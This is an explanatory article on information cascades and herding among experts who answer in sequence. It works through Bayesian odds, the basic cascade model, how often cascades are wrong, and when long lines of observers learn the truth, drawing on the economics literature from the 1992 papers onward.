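# Information cascades and herding in sequential expert opinion

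## Background: choosing after watching others choose

People often decide which restaurant to enter, whether to buy a newly issued share, or whether to prescribe a drug after seeing what others chose. Economists call learning from others' choices social learning. An information cascade is an extreme form of it, in which earlier choices weigh so heavily that a person's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence indicates. Someone who follows others for this reason increases the number of people who agree without adding any evidence.

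Suppose a hospital board asks ten specialists, one after another in the same room, whether a treatment works, and all ten say yes aloud. Every specialist after the first has heard the earlier answers and may have given them some weight. The ten answers could therefore rest on ten pieces of evidence or on only two. The board cannot tell which from the count, though it would be natural to assume that ten trained people had each looked into the matter and reached the same view.

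### Signals, actions and odds

Each specialist arrived with some evidence. One had run a small trial, another remembered a dozen patients, and a third had seen unpublished data. Evidence that one person has and the others cannot see directly is called a private signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, uses a very simple signal as its benchmark. The signal points one of two ways, and the probability p that it points to the truth is above one half. This probability is the signal's precision. The signals are also independent once the truth is fixed, so a specialist who sees misleading cases makes it no more likely that the next one did.

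Other people can see only a person's action, such as a purchase, a prescription, or, in this room, a yes or no. Everyone in the benchmark wants their action to match the truth, so each person picks the answer that looks more likely given their own signal and the actions they have watched so far. An action is therefore some evidence of the person's signal, and a listener has to judge how much.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form, which Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* works through. The new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

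Let p be 0.7, and let the odds that the treatment works start at 1 to 1. A favourable signal turns up 70 percent of the time if the treatment works and 30 percent of the time if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 7 to 3. One favourable signal moves the odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 70 percent. A second moves them to 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. An unfavourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 7, so it cancels a favourable one. Only the difference between the two counts therefore matters. Seven favourable signals and five unfavourable ones give the same odds as two favourable signals and no unfavourable ones.

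If all ten specialists answered from their own evidence alone, the board can multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times, which gives about 4,800 to 1 that the treatment works. If only the first two did so, and the other eight would have said yes whatever their evidence, the odds are 49 to 9, a little over 5 to 1, and the last eight answers should not change them. Those eight need not be timid or lazy to answer this way. After hearing two informative yeses, a third specialist with an unfavourable signal still faces odds of 7 to 3 in favour.

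If the treatment is useless, ten specialists who each go by their own evidence will all wrongly say yes about six times in a million. If the last eight instead follow the first two, all ten will say yes nine times in a hundred.

The public belief (called the "social belief" in the 2021 survey) is the probability that an outsider would assign after seeing only the record of earlier choices. In the second version of the story, it reaches 84 percent with the second answer and stays there. The other eight people still have their own signals, which could be favourable or unfavourable. If all eight were unfavourable, the board would still hear ten yeses, but someone who could see all ten signals would put the odds at about 160 to 1 against the treatment.

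All of this assumes that the outsider knows how the specialists reason and how good their evidence is, as everyone does in the benchmark. A real hospital board has to guess, and the guess matters because the same ten words can justify odds of 4,800 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on who had heard whom.

### Why seeing a choice is poorer than seeing the evidence

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare two arrangements. In the first, each person sees the signals of everyone who went before, so evidence accumulates without limit and, by the law of large numbers, the public belief comes arbitrarily close to certainty. In the second, people see only earlier actions, and in the benchmark model the public belief can get only so close to certainty. People end up acting alike in both cases, but in the second they are often all wrong.

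Early in the sequence, while people still act on their own signals, an observer can infer each person's signal from their action. The action therefore carries the same likelihood ratio as the signal, p to 1 − p (*Learning to Unlearn*, 2025). Information is first lost when someone would have acted the same way with either signal, because the observer can no longer tell which one they received.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example, credited to an anonymous referee, of how much information can be lost this way. A hundred people choose in sequence between two restaurants, A and B. Their shared prior favours A very slightly, at 51 to 49. Each person also has a private signal, all of equal quality, and 99 of the hundred signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and picks A. The second person infers that signal, which cancels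 her own signal for B, so she relies on the shared prior and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred eat at A, although anyone who had all hundred signals would be practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have counted two signals for B against one for A and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Her choice was reasonable, because she picked the restaurant that was more likely to be good given what she knew, but it hurt the 98 people behind her, who never learned what her signal was. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. It can be so harmful that people who did not yet know their place in line would all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

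Outside the benchmark, choices also lose information in more ordinary ways. A specialist with a large, clean trial and a specialist with a faint hunch both say yes, and the listener can't tell the difference from their answers. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, call this "behavioral coarsening," meaning that a person takes the same action for several different signals, so the action only partly reveals which one they had. A cascade is the limiting case, in which the person would take the same action whatever their signal.

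The reasons behind earlier choices also get lost. *Behind the Paradox of Logical People Ignoring Their Own Insights* (Brown, 2026) describes a patient who is fifteenth in the queue for a donor kidney. Her doctors know that the teams for the patients ahead of her refused the organ, but not why. One of those patients may have been too unstable for surgery, and another may have been a poorer tissue match, neither of which is evidence against the kidney. Her team reasons that something could be wrong with it and refuses it too. A one-line note explaining each refusal would have let her doctors disregard those that had nothing to do with the organ's quality.

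One objection to applying cascade models to experts is that experts can explain their reasoning, while diners in a queue see only what others chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, accept that communication leads people to the correct outcome if it is credible and costless. Those conditions are hard to meet in medicine or physics, where evidence can take weeks to read properly and some of it is confidential. They also point out that few physicists can examine the evidence on every major theory, so most have to accept other people's overall verdicts in place of the arguments.

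The useful distinction is therefore whether a verdict comes with its evidence, not whether anyone spoke. A specialist who says yes and shares her trial data makes her signal public. Without the data, her yes is an action in the theory's sense, however learned she is. Much expert opinion reaches other experts in that form, as a vote, a signature or a recommendation.

### The 1992 papers and their vocabulary

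According to the 2021 survey, sociologists and anthropologists had been modelling social influence since at least the 1970s, before economists took it up. They mostly used mechanical rules for how one person's opinion shifts towards another's. Three papers published in 1992 dropped these rules and assumed that people reason correctly by Bayes' rule and care only about making the right choice. In these models, everyone can still make the wrong choice, even when the group as a whole holds enough evidence to get it right.

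Banerjee's was one of them, though his formal model differs from the restaurant example. In the model, the options lie along a line, exactly one of them pays off, and some people have no signal. *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992) looks at investors who are offered newly issued shares one after another. Later investors see whether earlier ones bought, and can quickly reach the point where it is best to ignore their own information. Offerings therefore succeed or fail fast, and the bank selling the shares may prefer to split its customers into separate groups that communicate less.

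The third paper, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, extended the argument to any decision to adopt or reject something, and emphasized more than the other two how easily a cascade can break. It developed partly from a 1989 draft by Welch. Banerjee also had a version of his paper in 1989, and Bikhchandani and colleagues describe his work as independent of theirs.

Several of their examples concern experts. A referee who learns that another journal has turned a paper down should lean somewhat towards rejection, and a third referee who learns of two rejections should lean further. A doctor giving a second opinion is in the same position, so it may be wise, they suggest, not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

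Banerjee used "herd behavior" and the other two papers used "cascades" to mean essentially the same thing. The terms have since taken on different meanings. Hirshleifer and Teoh use "herding" for any similarity of behaviour that results from people interacting. The 2021 survey reserves "information cascade" for cases where a person's best action does not depend on their private signal, and uses "herd" for the outcome where everyone ends up acting alike.

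The distinction between a herd and a cascade matters because a herd can be healthy. If the ten specialists had shared all their data, and there had been enough of it, they would also have agreed. They would very probably have been right, and none of them would have ignored any evidence.

The 1992 set-up has lasted. Brown says the paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch has been cited more than 11,000 times. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), most theoretical work still has people act once, in an order they did not choose, after seeing something of what their predecessors did.

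### Other reasons why people agree

A case in the 1992 paper shows how hard it is to recognise a cascade from outside. For decades surgeons removed children's tonsils fairly routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938 some regions had half the national rate of the operation and others had three times that rate, and the only explanation investigators could find was a difference in "medical opinion". One would expect this variation if surgeons in each region had followed a few early local adopters, but also if they had trained at the same hospital or were reluctant to contradict a senior colleague. Regional rates cannot show that any surgeon set aside private doubts.

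Bikhchandani and colleagues expected most real cases to be mixtures of this kind, and the literature offers four main alternatives to a cascade:

- People may share evidence: if all ten specialists have read the same trial and know nothing else, they will agree without anyone copying anyone, and their ten answers rest on one piece of evidence.
- They may be protecting a reputation, like the managers in Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, who imitate other managers so that nobody finds out they are less able.
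- They may fear a sanction, as people do in a dictatorship that jails its dissidents.
- They may benefit directly from doing what others do, as with driving on the same side of the road, or using email once everyone else has it.

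## The basic model of an information cascade

The hospital board's line of specialists needs only a few more details to become the standard model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues set out in their 2021 survey:

- The treatment either works or is useless, and before anyone sees evidence the two are equally likely.
- Each specialist has one independent private signal of precision p, either favourable or unfavourable.
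- The specialists answer one at a time in a fixed order, and each can say only yes or no.
- Each hears all the earlier answers but learns nobody else's signal.
- Each cares only about being right. A specialist who finds yes and no equally likely to be right goes with their own signal.

The rule for ties affects the results. When Bikhchandani and colleagues introduced the model in 1992, they had undecided people toss a coin. The figures below use the own-signal rule instead. Answers reveal more under that rule, so the figures are more favourable than they would be with a coin toss.

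### The first four answers

The first specialist has only her own signal, so she says yes if it is favourable and no if it isn't. Everyone after her can work out her signal from her answer.

Suppose she says yes. If the second specialist also has a favourable signal, he says yes too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers, the odds return to 1 to 1, and he says no under the tie rule. Either way, his answer reveals his signal as well.

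The third specialist's position depends on whether the first two agreed. If both said yes and p is 0.7, she will be about 93 percent sure that the treatment works if her own signal is favourable, and 70 percent sure if it is unfavourable. She says yes in both cases, so she is in a cascade. The same reasoning holds for any p above one half, because two signals outweigh one of equal strength. Likewise, if the first two said no, she says no whatever her own signal. If they disagreed, their signals cancel and she follows her own, as the first specialist did.

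If the third specialist is in a cascade, the fourth knows that she would have said yes whatever her signal was. He learns nothing from her answer, faces the same choice she did, and says yes too, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagreed, the third specialist's answer reveals her signal, and the fourth is in the position the second was in. Suppose the third said yes. If the fourth has a favourable signal, he also says yes, which puts yes two ahead and starts a cascade with the fifth, but if his signal is unfavourable, he says no and the count is level again.

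Each person's choice therefore depends on how far one answer is ahead. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) gives the general rule that people follow their own signals when the lead is zero or one and ignore them when it is two. When the lead is larger, a listener realises that the most recent answers were copies, but discounting them still leaves a lead of two, so the listener follows the leading answer. Nobody has to remember the whole sequence because, as the 1992 paper notes, the difference between the two counts is a perfect substitute for it.

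Every cascade in this model therefore rests on the same net evidence, whether it starts with the third specialist or the thirteenth. A hundred specialists might split 98 to 2 because the first two pairs each disagreed, both specialists in the third pair said yes, and the other 94 followed. The odds that the treatment works are then 49 to 9, the same as after the sixth answer.

### How often the line is wrong

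The probabilities are easiest to derive by taking the specialists in pairs, starting from a level count. Both members of a pair receive correct signals with probability p², and both receive misleading ones with probability (1 − p)². They receive opposite signals with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the count is level again and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree starts a cascade. Three results follow:

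- The probability that no cascade has begun after k pairs is (2p(1 − p))^k, since every one of those pairs must have disagreed.
- A cascade is correct with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Pairs that disagree have no effect on which way it goes, so this is just the chance that two people who agree are both right.
- The expected number of people who act on their own signal is 2/(1 − 2p(1 − p)). Each pair agrees with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so it takes one divided by that many pairs, on average, to get agreement.

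When p is 0.7, the first pair disagrees 42 percent of the time. The probability that there is still no cascade is about 18 percent after two pairs and 1.3 percent after five. The cascade is correct with probability 0.49/0.58, or 84.5 percent. On average, about 3.4 people act on their own signals, however long the line is.

Haddadan and Gao derive the same probability of a correct cascade from the gambler's ruin problem. The gambler wins each one-dollar bet with probability p and stops when two dollars ahead or two dollars behind.

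The table shows how the results change with signal precision. The last column gives the chance that the majority is right when someone collects 100 signals directly and breaks any tie with a coin toss.

| Signal precision p | Cascade is correct | People who act on their own signal, on average | Majority of 100 pooled signals is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 59.9% | 3.96 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 69.2% | 3.85 | 98% |
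| 0.70 | 84.5% | 3.45 | 99.998% |
| 0.80 | 94.1% | 2.94 | over 99.999% |
| 0.90 | 98.8% | 2.44 | over 99.999% |

Specialists gain from listening to one another. At a precision of 0.7, a specialist who ignored the others would be right 70 percent of the time, while one in a cascade would be right 84.5 percent of the time. But the gain stops almost at once, so the hundredth specialist is hardly more likely to be right than the tenth. Pooling all hundred signals would cut the error rate from 15.5 percent to about 0.002 percent.

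Cascades compare even less well with pooled signals when each signal is weak. When p is barely above one half, watching others roughly doubles a person's small advantage over a coin toss, from 5 percentage points to 10 in the first row of the table. Pooling a hundred such signals would give a much larger advantage. The average number of people who act on their own signal rises as p falls towards one half, but stays below four. Even when p is close to one half, the chance that no cascade has begun after twenty people is under 0.1 percent.

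Under the coin-toss rule of 1992, cascades are wrong more often and start sooner. The second specialist's yes may be the result of a coin toss, which makes it weaker evidence, but the third specialist still follows two yeses. At a signal precision of 0.7, only 75.3 percent of cascades are correct. With very weak signals, the chance that no cascade has begun falls below 0.1 percent after ten people instead of twenty.

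### The same evidence in a different order

Suppose that the first four specialists have two favourable signals and two unfavourable ones. If the favourable signals come first, the first two specialists say yes and everyone after them does the same. If the unfavourable ones come first, everyone says no. Someone who saw all four signals would think the question evenly balanced in both cases. In each of the other four possible orders, the first two specialists disagree and so do the next two, so their answers cancel out and the fifth specialist relies on their own signal.

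Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order in which evidence arrived as well as on the evidence itself. It can produce sharp differences between otherwise similar groups. If two hospitals each question their own long line of specialists about the same treatment, and p is 0.7, they will settle on opposite answers about 26 percent of the time. A visitor who found one staff nearly all in favour and the other nearly all against would probably look for a difference in their patients or training, but there might be none. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore warn against looking for grand causes when a few people's early choices could explain many later ones.

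### Why good individual choices serve the group badly

Nobody in the line has made a mistake, but the people further back are worse off, as in the restaurant queue that Banerjee used to illustrate the herd externality. The more general term is information externality, which here means that people don't take into account how their choices affect what later people can learn.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, describe the trade-off behind it. The more precise a person's information about earlier choices, the more she relies on it, and the less her own choice reveals about her private signal. They also note that if all signals were public, the expected number of wrong choices in an infinite line of people would be finite, even with noisy two-valued signals like these. When people see only choices, that number is infinite, because some lines settle permanently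 on the wrong answer.

In a line of 100 specialists with p at 0.7, about 84 will be right on average if each hears all the earlier answers. If the first 19 instead answer without hearing one another, and the remaining 81 hear all the earlier answers, at least 91 will be right on average, because the majority among the first 19 is right about 97 percent of the time. The first 19 do worse, averaging 13.3 correct answers instead of 15.6, but the other 81 average at least 78 instead of 68.

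Each of the 19 would still do better by listening to the others, so someone has to enforce the arrangement. Courts and expert panels have tried several ways to do this (see "Speaking order, anonymity and simultaneous answers in expert panels").

### What the argument assumes

The argument that a large majority may carry little evidence depends on six premises:

1. People have few available actions, so someone can hold quite different beliefs and still give the same answer.
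2. They hear one another's answers but do not see the reasons behind them.
3. They know the order in which people answered, and so who had heard whom.
4. They are equally competent, meaning that their signals are equally precise.
5. They share the same aim, which is to be right.
6. They all reason correctly by Bayes' rule, and all know that the others do.

If these conditions hold, then once one answer leads by two, every later speaker repeats it regardless of their own evidence. A majority of any size may therefore rest on a net lead of two signals.

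The argument depends most on the specialists having few possible actions and not seeing each other's reasons. Suppose they had to state a percentage instead. After two favourable signals, the third specialist would say 93 percent or 70 percent, and everyone could tell which signal she had. Each new answer would therefore add evidence. Banerjee gives a similar example in which people guess an unknown average one after another, and their guesses converge on it. Cascades can return if the scale is coarser, though signals of varying strength can prevent them (see "When a long line of observers learns the truth").

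Sharing all the evidence would also prevent a cascade, but sharing only some of it may not. Bikhchandani and colleagues liken hearing a predecessor's signal to having a more precise signal of one's own, which makes wrong cascades rarer but still possible. Wrong cascades can also happen when people are able to ask a colleague why they said yes. If asking takes even a little effort, copying the answer eventually becomes the better choice.

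In the basic model, the two counts are enough, so losing track of the order does no harm. The order matters when people answer in groups. Eyster and Rabin (2011), in *Rational Observational Learning*, analyse people who state how confident they are, several at a time. Suppose three specialists independently say they are 70 percent confident in a treatment, and three more who heard them also say 70 percent. The first three answers together justify about 93 percent confidence, so each of the later three must have had fairly strong evidence against the treatment to say only 70. A listener who knows who heard whom should combine all six pieces of evidence and be about 7 percent confident, although nobody gave a figure below 70. Eyster and Rabin doubt that many people reason this way.

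The externality can reverse when people cannot tell how long a herd has lasted. In the model of *Informative Imitation* (2026), where people see only a few predecessors, a herd becomes more informative when uninformed people are more likely to join it. The section "What an observer can infer from a run of agreeing experts" covers what an outsider can still infer without knowing the order.

Unequal competence can make the group less or more accurate, depending on the order in which people speak. If the first specialist's precision is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70, the second specialist defers to her even when his signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. Their choices all depend on her signal and are right 71 percent of the time. If her precision were also 0.70, the group would reach 84.5 percent. A better-informed person who speaks late can instead break a cascade (see "Sudden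 onset and sudden reversal").

Differences in competence also make dissent more informative. In the basic model, nobody says no after two yeses. But if some specialists have much stronger evidence than others, a third who says no after two yeses probably has strong evidence, and Eyster and Rabin show that the fourth should then lean towards no. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, find that when people see only how many others chose each option, it can be best to follow the smaller group, provided that information is unequal enough and the well informed are not too common. For example, if one restaurant has a single diner and the one next door has four, the single diner may be a local who knows which is better.

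People who want something besides being right may herd less or more. Banerjee considers a bonus for being the first to find the right option, and suggests that such rewards exist in academia. A large bonus makes people resist the crowd for longer, but a small one doesn't change how the herd forms. Other motives favour agreement. An expert who wants to look competent, or who fears punishment for dissent, may say yes without a cascade, in which case even the early answers are doubtful evidence (see "Experts who follow others to protect their reputation" and "Concealed opinions and availability cascades in public beliefs about risk").

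Faulty reasoning can help the group. If the first ten specialists all greatly overrate their own evidence, each will follow it, and everyone after them will have ten informative answers to learn from. Treating every earlier answer as independent is a more worrying error. *Learning to Unlearn* compares a naive observer who makes this error with a rational one. Both stop using their own signals after two matching answers, but the naive observer grows more confident with each repetition. After ten yeses, she is as confident as if all ten specialists had answered from their own evidence alone, while the rational observer still counts only the first two. One new piece of contrary evidence would make the rational observer reconsider but would barely reduce the naive observer's confidence. Experiments can test which of the two real people resemble more closely (see "Laboratory tests on people and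 on language models").

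## When a long line of observers learns the truth

In the basic model, the public belief stops at 84.5 percent in favour of one answer when p is 0.7, however many specialists speak. Real groups differ in ways that could help them. Their members' evidence varies in strength, they can often say more than yes or no, and few members hear everyone who spoke before them. Economists have varied these features to find out when a line of people achieves asymptotic learning, meaning that the public belief approaches certainty in the truth as the line grows without limit.

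The public belief eventually settles. An outsider who reasons by Bayes' rule can never expect her belief to rise, because she would already have raised it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 always converges. When the question has two possible answers, the belief may become certain of the truth. It may stop partway, as in an information cascade, where no private signal can change anyone's answer. Or it may approach a limit that it never reaches, which economists call a limit cascade. In a limit cascade, a person with strong enough evidence would still dissent, but such people become rare so quickly that after some point none appear.

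Smith and Sørensen (2000) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that a herd forms in all of these cases, provided that everyone wants the same thing. The last thousand answers in a long line would therefore be unanimous whether the line had learned the truth or got stuck.

### How strong one person's evidence can be

The outcome depends on whether signals are bounded. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure anyone can become from their own evidence alone. They are unbounded if some people, however few, have evidence that could overturn any belief short of certainty, in either direction.

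Bikhchandani and colleagues give a bounded and an unbounded example in their survey. In both, each specialist privately sees a score s between 0 and 1. In the bounded example, scores have probability density 1/2 + s if the treatment works and 3/2 − s if it is useless. Starting from even odds, a specialist who sees s should believe that the treatment works with probability (1/2 + s)/2, which ranges from 0.25 for the lowest score to 0.75 for the highest. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, and the specialist's belief is s, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

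The table shows the public belief after an unbroken run of yeses in the basic model and in these two examples.

| Yeses in a row | Two-valued signals, p = 0.7 | Bounded scores | Unbounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 73.6% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 74.9% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 84.5% | just under 75% | 99.5% |

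The bounded scores produce a limit cascade. The first specialist says yes if her score is above 0.5. If she says yes, the second says yes if his score is above 0.25, so his yes is weaker evidence than hers, and the third specialist's is weaker still. The public belief approaches 75 percent without reaching it. A specialist with a very low score would still say no at any point. If one did so after ten yeses, the public belief would drop to about 50 percent. But a quarter of all lines end with everyone giving the wrong answer, which for practical purposes is as bad as a cascade.

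With unbounded scores, each further yes adds exactly 2 to the odds in favor of the treatment. The odds start at 1 to 1, rise to 3 to 1 and then 5 to 1, and reach 201 to 1 after a hundred yeses. Even then, the line can escape from a mistake. Only someone with an extremely low score would contradict a hundred colleagues, so a single no would turn the odds to about 2 to 1 against the treatment.

Smith and Sørensen proved that, with two possible truths and two possible answers, asymptotic learning occurs if and only if signals are unbounded.

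In the bounded case, nobody's own evidence can take them beyond some level, say 75 percent. Once the public belief passes that level, even the strongest contrary signal leaves a listener on the majority's side. Answers then stop carrying information, and the public belief stays where it is. Under suitable conditions, that belief never reflects more than two of the strongest possible signals, a limit Bikhchandani and colleagues call the Two-Signal Principle. The basic model, where cascades start after a net lead of two, reaches exactly that limit.

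For the unbounded half, suppose that the public belief settled at 90 percent. Each new person would then have a roughly constant chance of holding evidence strong enough to make them say no, and that chance would be higher if no were the right answer. Each choice would therefore give the outsider a noisy signal of about equal quality. Enough of these signals would make her certain, so her belief cannot have settled at 90 percent, or anywhere else short of certainty. The chance that she ends up certain of a falsehood is zero, because a Bayesian with a correct model is wrong one time in a hundred when she is 99 percent sure, one time in a thousand when she is 99.9 percent sure, and so on.

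### Answers finer than yes or no

Observers eventually learn the truth even from bounded signals if they state exact probabilities, since each answer then reveals the speaker's signal. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, credits Lee (1993) with the more general result that people eventually reach the ideal choice if they choose from a continuous range and do better the closer they come to it.

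*On the role of responsiveness in rational herds* (Ali, 2018) shows that learning can fail even when there are as many possible actions as possible beliefs, so herding does not come from having too few options. Learning depends instead on whether the decision is what Ali calls responsive, meaning that even a tiny change in belief changes the best action. If the decision is responsive, the line learns the truth with any informative signals. Otherwise, it needs unbounded signals.

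Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate an unresponsive decision with a continuous scale that has an upper limit. Suppose that specialists report a probability on a form that accepts nothing above 75 percent, and that their signals are the two-valued ones with p at 0.7. Everyone whose belief exceeds 75 percent reports 75. Once the record shows a net lead of three favourable signals, even a specialist with an unfavourable one is still 84.5 percent sure, so she reports 75 and a cascade begins. If the treatment works, a long enough line always ends in this cascade. If it is useless, the line still does so about 8 percent of the time, and otherwise the reports correctly fall towards zero, where the form sets no limit.

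In Banerjee's 1992 model, where the options lie along a line and exactly one pays off, observers can fail to learn the truth for a different reason. Choosing a point near the correct one earns nothing, so a small change in belief gives observers no reason to move slightly along the line. They stay on the most likely point, which may be one that an early observer wrongly chose.

Experts who give percentages usually round them, which makes their answers unresponsive too, but this can do little harm. If specialists with signals of precision 0.7 round to the nearest ten percent, a cascade starts at a net lead of five signals instead of two. The cascade is then correct 98.6 percent of the time, and an average of about twelve people reveal their signals before it begins, compared with three or four when answers are yes or no. More options do not always help, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues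 note that adding an attractive middle option can make people settle on it too early, when a choice without it would have kept them using their own signals.

### More than two possible truths

Many expert questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose that the right dose of a drug is low, medium or high, and that each doctor privately observes it with normally distributed error. A very high reading can make a doctor almost certain that the right dose is high, and a very low reading can make her almost certain that it is low. But no reading can make her almost certain that it is medium, because a middle reading is never overwhelmingly more likely under medium than under the alternatives. These ordinary signals are therefore not unbounded when there are three possible answers, and a reader of the two-answer theorem might expect the doctors to get stuck.

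*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that a long line of observers learns the truth if private evidence can always rule out a wrong action, even when it cannot identify the right one. This condition, called excludability, requires that for any two actions, an observer can receive a signal that makes them arbitrarily close to certain that the first is better than the second.

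In one simulation, the true state is the middle of three, and the prior gives it only a 10 percent chance. No signal could lead the first person to the correct action, so she takes one of the extreme ones. Later people with strong contrary signals switch to the other extreme, and others switch back. These switches gradually make the middle state more credible, until someone chooses the middle action and the rest of the line settles on it.

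A long line of observers can learn the truth if preferences are orderly, meaning that as the true value rises, people never return to an action they had left behind. Without such order, learning can fail. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) describes speculators deciding whether to buy shares that may be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. They want to buy undervalued shares because the price should recover, and overvalued shares because they hope to profit from a bubble. Only strong evidence that the shares are fairly valued would stop them, and normally distributed signals cannot provide it, so a herd can go on buying fairly valued shares by mistake.

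Kartik and colleagues had conjectured that the starting belief doesn't affect whether a herd like this is possible, at least when there are two actions. Chen disproves the conjecture with a three-state, two-action example. When the initial belief treats the two extreme states as equally likely, repeated choices of the same action move the public belief to a point where signals no longer affect choices. When the initial belief favours one extreme, the same choices make observers increasingly confident in that extreme, and the public belief never reaches that point. Except for beliefs at which a cascade exists from the beginning, almost every starting belief leads to learning.

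Giving the speculators a third option, selling a small amount, restores learning from any starting belief that rules nothing out. But learning can fail again when Chen replaces the normal distribution of errors with the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve with a thicker upper tail. A very high reading is then at most about 7.4 times as likely under overvaluation as under undervaluation. This limits how strongly any one reading can count against undervaluation, so a confident herd of buyers can be wrong forever. A real panel is unlikely to know the shape of its members' errors that far out in the tails.

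### Who hears whom

So far, each specialist has heard every earlier answer. Kartik and colleagues trace the general treatment of partial observation to Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar (2011), who studied the case of two possible truths and two actions. They found that learning requires "expanding observations", which means that people far down the line must not all observe only the same few early people. For example, if every specialist hears only the first three answers, the thousandth knows no more than the fourth did.

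With unbounded signals, expanding observations are also sufficient for the line to learn the truth. The argument, known as the improvement principle, is that a person can always do as well as someone she observes by copying them, and a little better by departing from their choice when her own evidence is strong enough. Accuracy therefore keeps rising along chains of observation, even if each person sees only one predecessor.

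Bounded signals need a different remedy, such as having some people decide without knowing what others chose. Suppose that every specialist whose place in line is a perfect square (the first, fourth, ninth and so on) answers without hearing anyone, and that everyone else hears all the earlier answers and knows about the arrangement. Only 100 of the first 10,000 specialists are isolated, but with p at 0.7 the majority of those 100 is right 99.998 percent of the time. As the line grows, the isolated share shrinks towards zero, but the evidence from their answers keeps growing without limit. Economists call these people guinea pigs or sacrificial lambs because they give up the benefit of other people's information. Proposals to isolate panel members use the same idea.

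Whether it helps to keep people from hearing each other's opinions depends on how much the strength of their evidence varies. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by how often one final observer, such as a manager listening to advisers, chooses correctly. In its opening example, three people have equally precise two-valued signals. The third does better if the second has not heard the first, for the same reason as in Banerjee's restaurant queue.

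Letting everyone hear all earlier opinions can be better than isolating some people if some have far stronger evidence than others. A specialist who breaks a long run of yeses shows that her evidence is strong enough to outweigh it, and one who later reverses her shows that his is stronger still. Listeners could not draw those inferences if the dissenters had spoken in isolation. Noguchi and colleagues calculate the best number of guinea pigs, the people who speak in isolation, for a mixture of ordinary signals and occasional conclusive ones. That number falls as conclusive signals become more common, eventually to zero, and it falls sooner when the ordinary signals are poor.

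People may also see only a random sample of earlier answers, without knowing who gave them or when. A small sample can prevent the line from learning at all. If p is 0.7 and each specialist sees one earlier answer drawn at random, that answer is as reliable as her own signal. When the two disagree, she has no reason to prefer either, so she too is right 70 percent of the time, and so is everyone after her.

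Specialists do better when each hears the answers of two random earlier colleagues. A specialist who hears two matching answers follows them, but one who hears a yes and a no relies on her own signal, which adds new evidence. In the long run almost everyone is right unless the first two specialists were both wrong, which happens 9 percent of the time and means that nobody ever hears a correct answer. Hearing two random colleagues therefore leads to the right answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for hearing all of them, though this is still not asymptotic learning. Samples that favour famous early figures are more dangerous because everyone again listens to the same few people.

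In some fields people see others' results but not their choices, a situation Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) study in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*. For example, a parent may know how many children at school fell ill but not how many had been vaccinated. Few illnesses could mean that the disease is mild, or that it is dangerous but most parents had vaccinated against it. If private information is poor, parents mostly act on public information, so others can predict their choices and easily interpret the illness figures. If private information is good, parents' choices are harder to predict and learning can stall. Better private information can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, until it becomes so good that they no longer need to learn from one another.

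### Learning that is certain but slow

Asymptotic learning is a property of an infinite line. The unbounded scores in the table produce it, but it may be of little use to a line of ordinary length. After ten yeses in a row, the odds that the treatment works are 21 to 1. If it does work, someone who saw ten of the scores directly would typically have odds of around 22,000 to 1.

Mistakes can also last a long time. When the treatment works, the first ten specialists all wrongly say no about 3.1 percent of the time, and the first hundred do so about 0.32 percent of the time. Each tenfold increase in length makes such a run about ten times rarer but misleads ten times as many people, so it adds about as much to the expected number of wrong answers as the previous increase did. That expected number is therefore infinite, although every line contains only a finite number of mistakes.

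Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, prove that people learn more slowly from actions than from signals, whatever the distribution of signals. The logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of people when they see signals, but more slowly when they see only actions, though some distributions come as close to proportional growth as one likes. If signals are normally distributed and people see only actions, it grows in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of people.

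If signals point the right way about 69 percent of the time, close to the 70 percent used above, their formula, used as an approximation, gives odds of roughly 200 to 1 after a million people in a line that is heading for the truth. Ten or eleven openly shared signals would typically give similar odds. The expected time until the last mistake is infinite. The delay comes from long runs between reversals rather than from frequent reversals, which Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show are very unlikely for any distribution.

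Vives explains why learning slows as it proceeds. As the public belief strengthens, fewer people have evidence strong enough to make them dissent. Each further agreement still adds evidence, but less than the one before, because agreement was already likely.

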